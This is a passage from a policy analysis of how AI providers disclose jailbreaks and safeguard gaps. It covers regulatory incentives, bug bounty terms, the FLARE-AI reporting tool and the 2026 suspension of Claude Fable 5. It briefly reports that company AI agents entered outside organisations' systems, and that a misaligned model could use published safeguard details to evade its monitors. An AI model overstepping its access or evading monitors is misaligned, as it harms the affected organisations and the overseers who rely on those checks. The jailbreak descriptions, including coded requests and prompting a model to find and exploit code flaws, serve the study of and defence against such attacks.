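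The most useful safe harbour for known gaps would be narrow. It would stop the regulator from fining a provider for a gap that the provider promptly reported. The provider would still be liable for any harm the gap caused, and the regulator could still restrict the model if it was too dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to guide the state's lawmakers, describes a more generous reward, in which a developer that tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting. This would work badly for jailbreaks, because new ones keep appearing after release and the regulator would lose the reports when it needed them.

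Graduated restrictions encourage disclosure even though the regulator uses them more often. In the table, a provider that discloses is three times as likely to face a restriction as in the starting case, but loses only a quarter as much when restricted, so its expected loss is lower. The regulator must keep full suspension for providers that conceal gaps, because if it responded mildly to everyone, those providers would also lose less.

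### Why a disclosure duty needs a testing duty

A provider that doesn't test for a gap can't be penalized for concealing it, so it may save money by not testing. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of finding a serious gap. If the gap exists, an outsider has a 30% chance of discovering it later, which is high enough that a provider that knew of the gap would disclose it, at an average cost of $60 million. Testing therefore costs $10 million plus half of $60 million, or $40 million on average. A provider that doesn't test has a 15% chance (50% × 30%) of facing the $200 million suspension, but no penalty for concealment, since it didn't know about the gap. Not testing therefore costs $30 million on average, $10 million less than testing.

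A larger penalty for concealment makes no difference here, because a provider that doesn't test never pays it. A penalty for failing to test makes a difference if it raises the average cost of not testing by more than $10 million. Testing may also let a provider close a gap before anyone finds it. The example leaves out this benefit, which is smaller for flaws that have no complete fix.

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to test how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Mandatory disclosure requires it to publish both, which makes testing less valuable to firms, so fewer of them test.

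A firm may pay much more for a test if it can hide a bad result. In an invented example, a product costs nothing to make, and buyers value it at anything from nothing to $100. Half of such products are harmless and half do $40 of harm to each buyer. Under Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm would pay up to $1 per potential customer for a test whose result it had to publish. If it could hide a bad result, and half of its rivals were testing, it would pay nearly $6.

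Firms face some pressure to disclose because buyers may assume the worst about any firm that publishes nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show why this pressure is too limited to force every firm to disclose. A silent firm may not have tested its product, and buyers can't tell whether it has. The pressure is probably weaker still for AI misuse, because the victims are mostly people other than the buyers. A customer who uses a chatbot to write marketing emails loses nothing if someone else uses it to plan a cyberattack.

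Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much a duty to disclose discourages testing. If the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, mandatory disclosure would be better. In practice, regulators don't know enough to do that, and the tests they prescribe are narrow. US rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. An AI rule that required testing against 1,000 random attacks would have the same weakness, since a provider could pass without learning anything about attackers who adapt.

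*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) proposes a different solution for pollution, with higher fines for firms that did not investigate. A firm that had investigated would avoid the higher fine whatever it found. But regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm looked. AI regulators have some advantage because they can ask for records of computing time and expert hours, and check whether testers were free to invent new attacks.

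Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. To make that duty effective, the AI Office would have to specify how much effort and what kinds of attack it expects, and revise both as attackers improve.

### Written records and lawsuits

Even a company that wants to test may worry that the records will be used against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found on its own. Lawyers at the time warned that an internal audit could become a "prosecutorial road map".

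AI providers have similar reasons for concern. A red-team report that describes an unfixed jailbreak helps engineers, but it would also help a victim's lawyer show that the company knew of the danger. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document such risks anyway.

Several American states responded to the environmental problem by making records of regular self-audits confidential. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), these records were exempt from disclosure in lawsuits and could not be used as evidence in court. Some states also gave immunity from penalties to firms that reported and corrected their violations.

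The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered less in 1995. It would waive the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the firm had found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within ten days and corrected it within 60. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003. Confidentiality for audits and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, but sweeping immunity increased both because firms had less reason to prevent pollution. This is evidence that modest protection can encourage firms to look for problems, although factory emissions are much easier to measure than the strength of an AI safeguard.

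An AI regulator would need to change the EPA's conditions before using them. A provider can usually block a particular jailbreak within 60 days, but it can't correct the underlying weakness. A rule that rewarded only complete corrections would exclude the gaps a regulator most needs to hear about. The regulator could instead ask the provider to reduce the risk to an agreed level and keep testing. It would also need to drop the EPA's exclusion of violations that might cause serious harm, at least for gaps that nobody has yet exploited.

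Written records can also protect a company. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* divides AI risks into three bands, as safety regulators do. Some risks are intolerable whatever the precautions, such as those from the uses the act bans. Others are low enough to leave alone. High-risk systems fall between the two, and the ALARP principle described earlier applies to them. A provider that left a problem unfixed because the fix was too expensive can defend that decision much more easily if it recorded the cost of the fix and how much risk it would have removed.

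The usefulness of that defence is uncertain because the act sets no numerical thresholds. Fabian Teichmann notes in the article that the act leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to settle what is acceptable, and that some harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, are hard to measure. A court might accept a provider's calculation, or decide years later that the provider had put too low a value on other people's safety. Until there are standards or court decisions, company lawyers have reason to advise engineers to put less in writing.

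### When a regulator should restrict a model

A regulator that learns of a gap has its own comparison to make. It should restrict the model when

H − S > B

where H is the expected harm from misuse of the model, S is the harm the same attackers would do anyway with existing tools, and B is the benefit that honest users would lose. The difference H − S is the added harm, which is all that a restriction can prevent.

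Suppose a jailbreak lets attackers use a model to find flaws in software, and the regulator expects them to do $80 million of damage with it over the next month. If the regulator suspends the model, most attackers will switch to a rival model and still do $60 million of damage, so the added harm from leaving the model available is $20 million. Honest users can switch too, but they would still lose $30 million, including $10 million from attacks that security teams would have prevented with the suspended model. Suspension costs more than it saves, so the regulator should leave the model on the market. If no rival could do the same work and attackers would do only $10 million of damage without the model, the added harm would be $70 million and suspension would be justified.

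The regulator should also consider measures milder than suspension. Suppose the provider can block searches for software flaws while leaving everything else available. This prevents $15 million of the added harm and costs honest users $5 million, for a net gain of $10 million, compared with a net loss of $10 million from suspension.

Uncertainty can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a small chance that the jailbreak leads to a $5 billion attack that no other tool would allow. Suspension becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds 0.2%, because 0.2% of $5 billion covers the $10 million shortfall. The regulator should leave the model alone if the chance is 0.1%, but act quickly if it is 1%. None of the safeguard tests described so far could determine which figure is right. In such cases the regulator has to rely on expert judgement, and it should say so rather than present an estimate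 as a measurement.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold further. A regulator can lift a mistaken suspension, but it can't undo a death or take back a weapon-building method that attackers have learned. If the regulator counts irreversible losses at three times their monetary value, suspension is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 0.07%. The choice of three is political. European law has a precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against severe harm before the science is certain, and a principle of proportionality, which limits the burdens they may impose in doing so, but neither specifies a multiplier.

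Precaution also needs a limit, because otherwise a large enough imagined disaster would justify banning almost anything. Suspending an AI system can itself do irreversible harm, for example if security teams lose a tool that would have found a critical flaw before attackers did.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much the case for a restriction depends on S. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that Anthropic maintained the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. If Anthropic was right, S was nearly as large as H and a suspension could prevent very little harm. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling a working cyber weapon, which would imply a large added harm. Running the same requests through rival models would have settled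 much of the disagreement.

A published rule of this kind would also encourage disclosure. A provider that found a minor gap could work out that a restriction was unlikely and lower its estimate of q. If it couldn't predict the regulator's response, it would have to treat every gap as possible grounds for suspension.

### Publishing gaps that attackers can read

Providers could also tell the public about known gaps. Customers could then protect themselves, researchers could work on fixes, and rival companies could check whether their own models have the same gaps. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure also creates a record that people can check a company's later statements against, and that companies may improve their practices when competitors publicly show better ones.

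Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing details of safeguards could help adversaries evade them, and add that a misaligned AI model could use the same information against its own monitors. This objection to disclosure is stronger for language models than for ordinary software. When a software company publishes a flaw along with a patch, customers can install the patch, which reduces the attacker's advantage. A provider that publishes a jailbreak may have only a partial fix to offer, so attackers could benefit from the details for much longer.

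The usual response is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues recommend summaries for the public and secure channels for regulators. Brundage and colleagues would publish shortened or redacted audit reports and give the full text to company boards and some regulators.

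Suppose testers discover that a model answers dangerous cyber requests if the user writes them in a particular code. The public could be told that a universal jailbreak for cyber requests exists, how many expert hours it took to find and what the provider is doing about it. Businesses that build on the model would also need to know that encoded text can evade the filters, so they can block such text. Only the regulator and a few trusted testers need the code itself and the logs that might show whether anyone has used it.

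This arrangement reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. Attackers who hear that a jailbreak exists learn that a search can succeed, and a warning sent to thousands of businesses will probably leak. If a gap could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider may need to delay even the public summary until it has blocked the known attack.

Selective disclosure also gives providers an excuse to withhold embarrassing facts. Anthropic's proposal would sensibly require a provider to state what kind of information it had removed from a public document, and an independent evaluator with the complete version to publish an opinion on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic also proposes that the public version should lead readers to a similar conclusion about the overall risk as the complete version would. A provider couldn't meet that standard if it left out a universal jailbreak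 that defeated its main safeguard.

### Whether governments should be able to block a model

Some people in the industry now want the US government to be able to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency laws were the right policy in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Rules that went further might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He believes that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, have since made the risks clear.

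Amodei would require outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power and let the government "block or deter deployment" if the results showed unacceptable risk. The government could act only on risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow", so his own argument for waiting until risks are clear still partly applies to risks other than cyberattacks. He compares his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But aviation already has numerical safety limits, and an AI agency would have to write its own before it could certify anything.

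Amodei also sets out the usual case against regulation, which is that rules can reduce a product's benefits and discourage new products, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs. Later in the essay, he complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Because companies replace their leading AI models so often, even a few months' delay from a blocking power could deprive users of substantial benefits. The power would rarely cause delay, though, if the agency stepped in only after a poor evaluation instead of approving every release.

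Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's proposal exempts smaller companies, covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. But judging by FAR.AI's comparison of four companies, a strict standard for jailbreaks would hurt some of Anthropic's large competitors more than Anthropic. That is a reason for someone else to write the standard, though it doesn't show that the standard would be wrong.

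Rozenshtein's account of the Fable 5 order illustrates the danger of arbitrary decisions. Two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from all customers. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. He wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. This is an argument against relying on improvised uses of export law, and it is weaker against a power that a statute carefully limits.

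Anthropic offers several possible limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a restriction, though in an emergency it could issue a temporary order that would lapse unless the court upheld it. It might have to treat models of equal capability alike. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk and allowed to intervene only in listed circumstances. These include missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

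The last item on that list recreates the problem at the start of this section, because a developer that candidly reported a significant risk would give the agency legal grounds for a restriction, while one that described the same risk as moderate might avoid it. An independent evaluator could contradict the developer, but developers may look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It would be simpler to let the agency order its own test whenever it had reason to doubt a report, so that it could impose a restriction even if the developer didn't admit the risk.

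Favouritism would discourage disclosure as well as being unfair. If a company on bad terms with the government believes that reporting a gap brings a 60% chance of suspension instead of 30%, its average cost of disclosing in the earlier example doubles to $120 million. Silence costs $75 million even with good audits, so the company would not report the gap.

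## What providers have disclosed in practice

According to Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks before launch. OpenAI published this even though readers could conclude that more such jailbreaks remain. Other companies have published less, and most of the largest have no programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

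### Known gaps in published safety documents

A company usually describes its safety tests in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model. It can admit in general terms that bypasses exist, name the subjects they affect, or give a measured rate. In its statement about GPT-5.6, OpenAI names the subject, so a regulator knows which filter to ask about.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that its filters step in during fewer than 5% of sessions and pass the request to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the launch. This figure includes dangerous requests that the filters caught and innocent ones that they stopped by mistake. It leaves out the dangerous requests they missed, so a filter that never stepped in would have a rate of 0% even if it missed every attack. The figure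 is useful to customers who worry about refusals, but it doesn't measure how well the filters stop attackers.

Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak, but the company evidently expected some to appear later. It began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks. Even customers whose contracts promised no retention could not opt out.

In July 2026, after its dispute with the US government, Anthropic described one bypass of Fable 5 in some detail. The model had written code showing how to exploit a software vulnerability, and Anthropic listed eight other models that could do the same. Few public statements about a jailbreak contain so much that readers can check. But Anthropic published this one after the government had acted, and used it to argue that the bypass was a borderline case.

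Anthropic also published a list of activities that Fable 5's cyber filters are not meant to stop, such as scams that involve no malware. Separate filters cover some of these activities. Deployers need to know about intended limits like these as well as known gaps. A bank that relied on the cyber filters to block fraudulent emails would be unprotected if no other filter covered those emails.

### Nine companies and the same questions

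The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on the same questions, using their published documents and, for five of them, survey answers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the index covers the models that preceded Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Three of the questions bear on whether the public would hear about a gap that outside testers found.

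| Company and model | Who tested the model before release? | Who controls publication of the results? | When did the outside tests finish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also wrote its own summary | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | British and American government institutes and several private groups | OpenAI must approve results from before release and has the final say on its system card | After broad use inside the company |
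| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three private groups | Google DeepMind has the final say on its model card | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Several private groups, one of which tested resistance to jailbreaks | Not stated | Before broad use inside the company |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | No outside testers | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |

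OpenAI gives the fullest answers, including some unflattering ones. It lets testers publish freely if they repeat their work on the released model, and it checks its summaries with them for accuracy. But readers of a system card still see only the results that the company agreed to print. None of the nine companies mentions an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its safeguards work.

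Outside testing is voluntary in most places. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

A panel of seven experts graded the companies for the index. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The text of the index gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table has a C, and so does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

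The grades for information sharing are higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they measure little about the disclosure of known gaps. Their ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do well on all of these without disclosing a jailbreak it has not fixed. The risk assessment grades, a C+ for each of the three leading companies, are more relevant because they cover outside testing and payments for reported flaws.

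A comparison of published documents cannot count the gaps that companies kept to themselves. Suppose one company finds 20 gaps and publishes ten, another finds four and publishes all four, and a third never searches and so publishes none. The third company looks safest, and even the second, which disclosed everything it found, looks worse by comparison. Correcting this ranking requires knowing how many gaps each company found and how hard it searched, which requires access to the companies' records.

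### How long disclosure takes

There is very little public evidence on how quickly companies disclose jailbreaks, partly because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, confidentiality terms hide how fast companies respond to reports. The closest available evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which companies' own AI agents entered outside systems. No user had jailbroken the models, so these incidents were not attacks on safeguards and are evidence only of how quickly companies disclose problems.

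Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered outside organisations' systems in incidents going back to April, about three months earlier. In September, Google confirmed an event from May, about four months earlier. California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days after the company discovers it. The three- and four-month delays are counted from the incidents themselves, so they are upper limits on how long each company stayed silent after finding out.

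The average delay in these two cases, three and a half months, would also be too low for the industry because it leaves out incidents that are still secret. If a third company had kept an April incident secret until December, the true average would be at least five months.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

AI vendors seldom invite reports of jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks, compared with 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs. It classed 16% of vendors as proactive, meaning they specify which AI flaws they will consider. Another 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them.

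The largest developers' programmes differ mainly in which flaws they accept and whether the finder may talk about them afterwards.

| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Highest payment | May the researcher publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal ones, from applicants it has accepted | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
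| OpenAI, biology (April to June 2026) | Universal ones, from people it invited or accepted | $25,000 | No, a confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Google | No | $20,000 for other flaws | Yes, with advance notice |
| Meta | No | $30,000 for other flaws | Yes, after a reasonable time for investigation |
| xAI | No | About $20,000 for other flaws | After xAI closes the report |

The index's summary says Meta's programme covers catastrophic risks, but its detailed comparison says the programme covers only privacy and security flaws, such as the extraction of training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Meta excludes jailbreaks.

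Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms for biology. Accepted researchers receive free access to a copy of the latest model with its live filters, and a set of harmful questions to try to make it answer. Anthropic grades the results by an internal rubric and pays at its sole discretion. Researchers may say they took part but may not reveal a jailbreak without permission. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got the model to answer all five test questions, and smaller discretionary sums for partial success. Someone who found a second, unrelated universal jailbreak had no assurance of being paid.

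There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a biological jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, and one that Anthropic has blocked may still work on a rival's model. The risk to other models is also a reason to let the researcher warn the rival, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the agreements allow this. They propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential, letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period, and exempting reports to governments and other affected developers. These terms would protect the public about as well as the current agreements do, but would give the company's reputation less protection.

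Strict terms may also drive testers away. Programmers on the forum Hacker News largely criticized OpenAI's agreement, in part because researchers would have to keep quiet even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media, where attackers can read them before anyone has fixed them.

Anthropic's cyber programme avoids most of these problems. Researchers sign no confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because the US government had just cut off Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They also suspect that the difference between its terms and the stricter ones for biology reflects external pressure more than the severity of the risk. The timing fits, but biology may also have stricter terms because a biological recipe is harder to make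 harmless than a software flaw, which its owner can patch. The programme offers no money, so it relies on people willing to do skilled work for credit or out of concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. The protection is doubtful, however. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow the policy and to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it lists adversarial testing of its models as out of scope. A cautious researcher would want Anthropic to clarify this before sending a report.

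Anthropic has published its draft severity scale for cyber, but in other areas companies still grade severity by criteria that researchers generally can't see. Established testers do only somewhat better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

### An unanswered report and the reasons for exclusion

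In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This account of a single case comes from the person who sent the report, who is campaigning for better channels. xAI may have acted on the report without replying. But the company can handle reports promptly. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI usually assesses conventional security flaws within about a day and resolves them in about three weeks. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in a later xAI model, Grok 4.5, so whatever xAI did with the report, it had not fixed the wider problem.

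Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this passage, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a company can quickly stop a known family of attacks and still need years to fix the underlying weakness. Paying for reports wouldn't end jailbreaks if the repair takes that long, but that is no reason for Google to go without the reports, since a long repair seems to make early warning more valuable.

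The product's built-in reporting tools are a poor replacement. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak, and no assurance that anyone would act on a report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the fear of creating evidence for lawsuits may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports. No company has given this as its motive.

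FAR.AI attacked models from four companies. The two whose models withstood the attacks, Anthropic and OpenAI, pay for jailbreak reports, while Google and xAI exclude them. Four companies are too few to show that paying for reports makes a model safer. A company that spends heavily on its filters is probably also more willing to invite people to attack them.

### FLARE-AI

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the person who finds it usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members share such information, but outsiders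 can't see how much they use it.

Nine of the 12 reporting systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. These totals understate the restrictions on jailbreakers, because the nine include programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for security vulnerabilities, while the biology programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI have much tighter terms. The information requested also varies widely. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

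FLARE-AI is a free online form that produces one report for many recipients. It opens with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material can be a crime, so anyone who answers yes to the last question is directed to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through the form. Everyone else must fill in six fields, and the longest version of the form has 30 in total. The software then writes the report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive it. The researcher chooses among them or just downloads the file. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of working jailbreaks.

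Experts at one recipient, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where they see a need, arrange coordinated disclosure with the affected companies. In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately and publish after an agreed delay. The center has handled software flaws this way since 1988. If a researcher reported a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, the center could negotiate a single publication date with all of them.

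FLARE-AI can't make a company read a report or fix a flaw. It also doesn't yet produce reports in the form that regulators such as the AI Office require, although some recipients could forward them. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions by having security researchers report flaws they had already found. They leave to future work whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. When they released it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so a researcher who wanted to warn every affected company still had to send most copies by hand.

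## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive warned US officials that his company's researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The government restricted the model about a day later, and by Friday night Anthropic had disabled it for every customer in the world. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public already used widely.

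| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warns senior officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
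| 18 June | Four members of Congress send the department twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### Launch and shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 has much stronger filters, and anyone could buy it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had changed its position. Less than three months before the launch, Anthropic had considered this kind of model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Anthropic later explained that, in the month before launch, it moved staff from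 other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

When the company released Fable 5, it said that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any provider. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and probably universal ones in time, and it relied on monitoring to catch them.

Amazon's researchers wrote a series of prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. If that is accurate, the filter could not use the wording of the request to distinguish an attacker from a programmer maintaining the code, because both would ask for the same thing.

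Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had no obvious commercial reason to want the model shut down. Nolan cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

Amodei then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. During one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any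 foreign person. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving many of them. Identity checks therefore affect how broad a restriction has to be, as well as how easily attackers can gain access, although few people would want to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

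### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously led the White House's work on AI, published the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak in the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. According to Tom's Hardware, officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

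Officials objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the flaw. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning. Sacks accused Anthropic, which had always said that safety came first, of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic maintained that the flaw was minor, and on 30 June it published results from running the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could write the same exploit demonstration.

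The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and that nobody had previously mentioned a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the officials spent those hours discussing a jailbreak and raised national security only at the end. In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it had moved quickly to address the bypass but didn't say whether Amodei had first refused to do so.

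Much of the dispute comes from the two sides assessing different things. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. The official was considering what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was considering what the Amazon technique had actually extracted. Fable 5 could be exceptionally dangerous without its filters even though this bypass was trivial.

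The disagreement then depends on how strongly a trivial bypass suggests a worse one. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials had put the chance of a serious hole in the filters at 5% on launch day. Testers would find a minor bypass within days 90% of the time if there were a serious hole, and 60% of the time if there weren't, because even good filters have small flaws. Finding a minor bypass would then raise the chance of a serious hole only to about 7%, and an official who had accepted 5% at launch would need a reason to find 7% intolerable three days later. But if good filters had minor bypasses only 10% of the time, the same discovery would raise the chance to 32%, and alarm would be reasonable.

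Experience supports the higher figure for good filters. Anthropic had said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the end of 2025. Amazon's discovery was therefore weak evidence that Fable 5's filters were unusually bad.

### A second reported reason

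*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed source and could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

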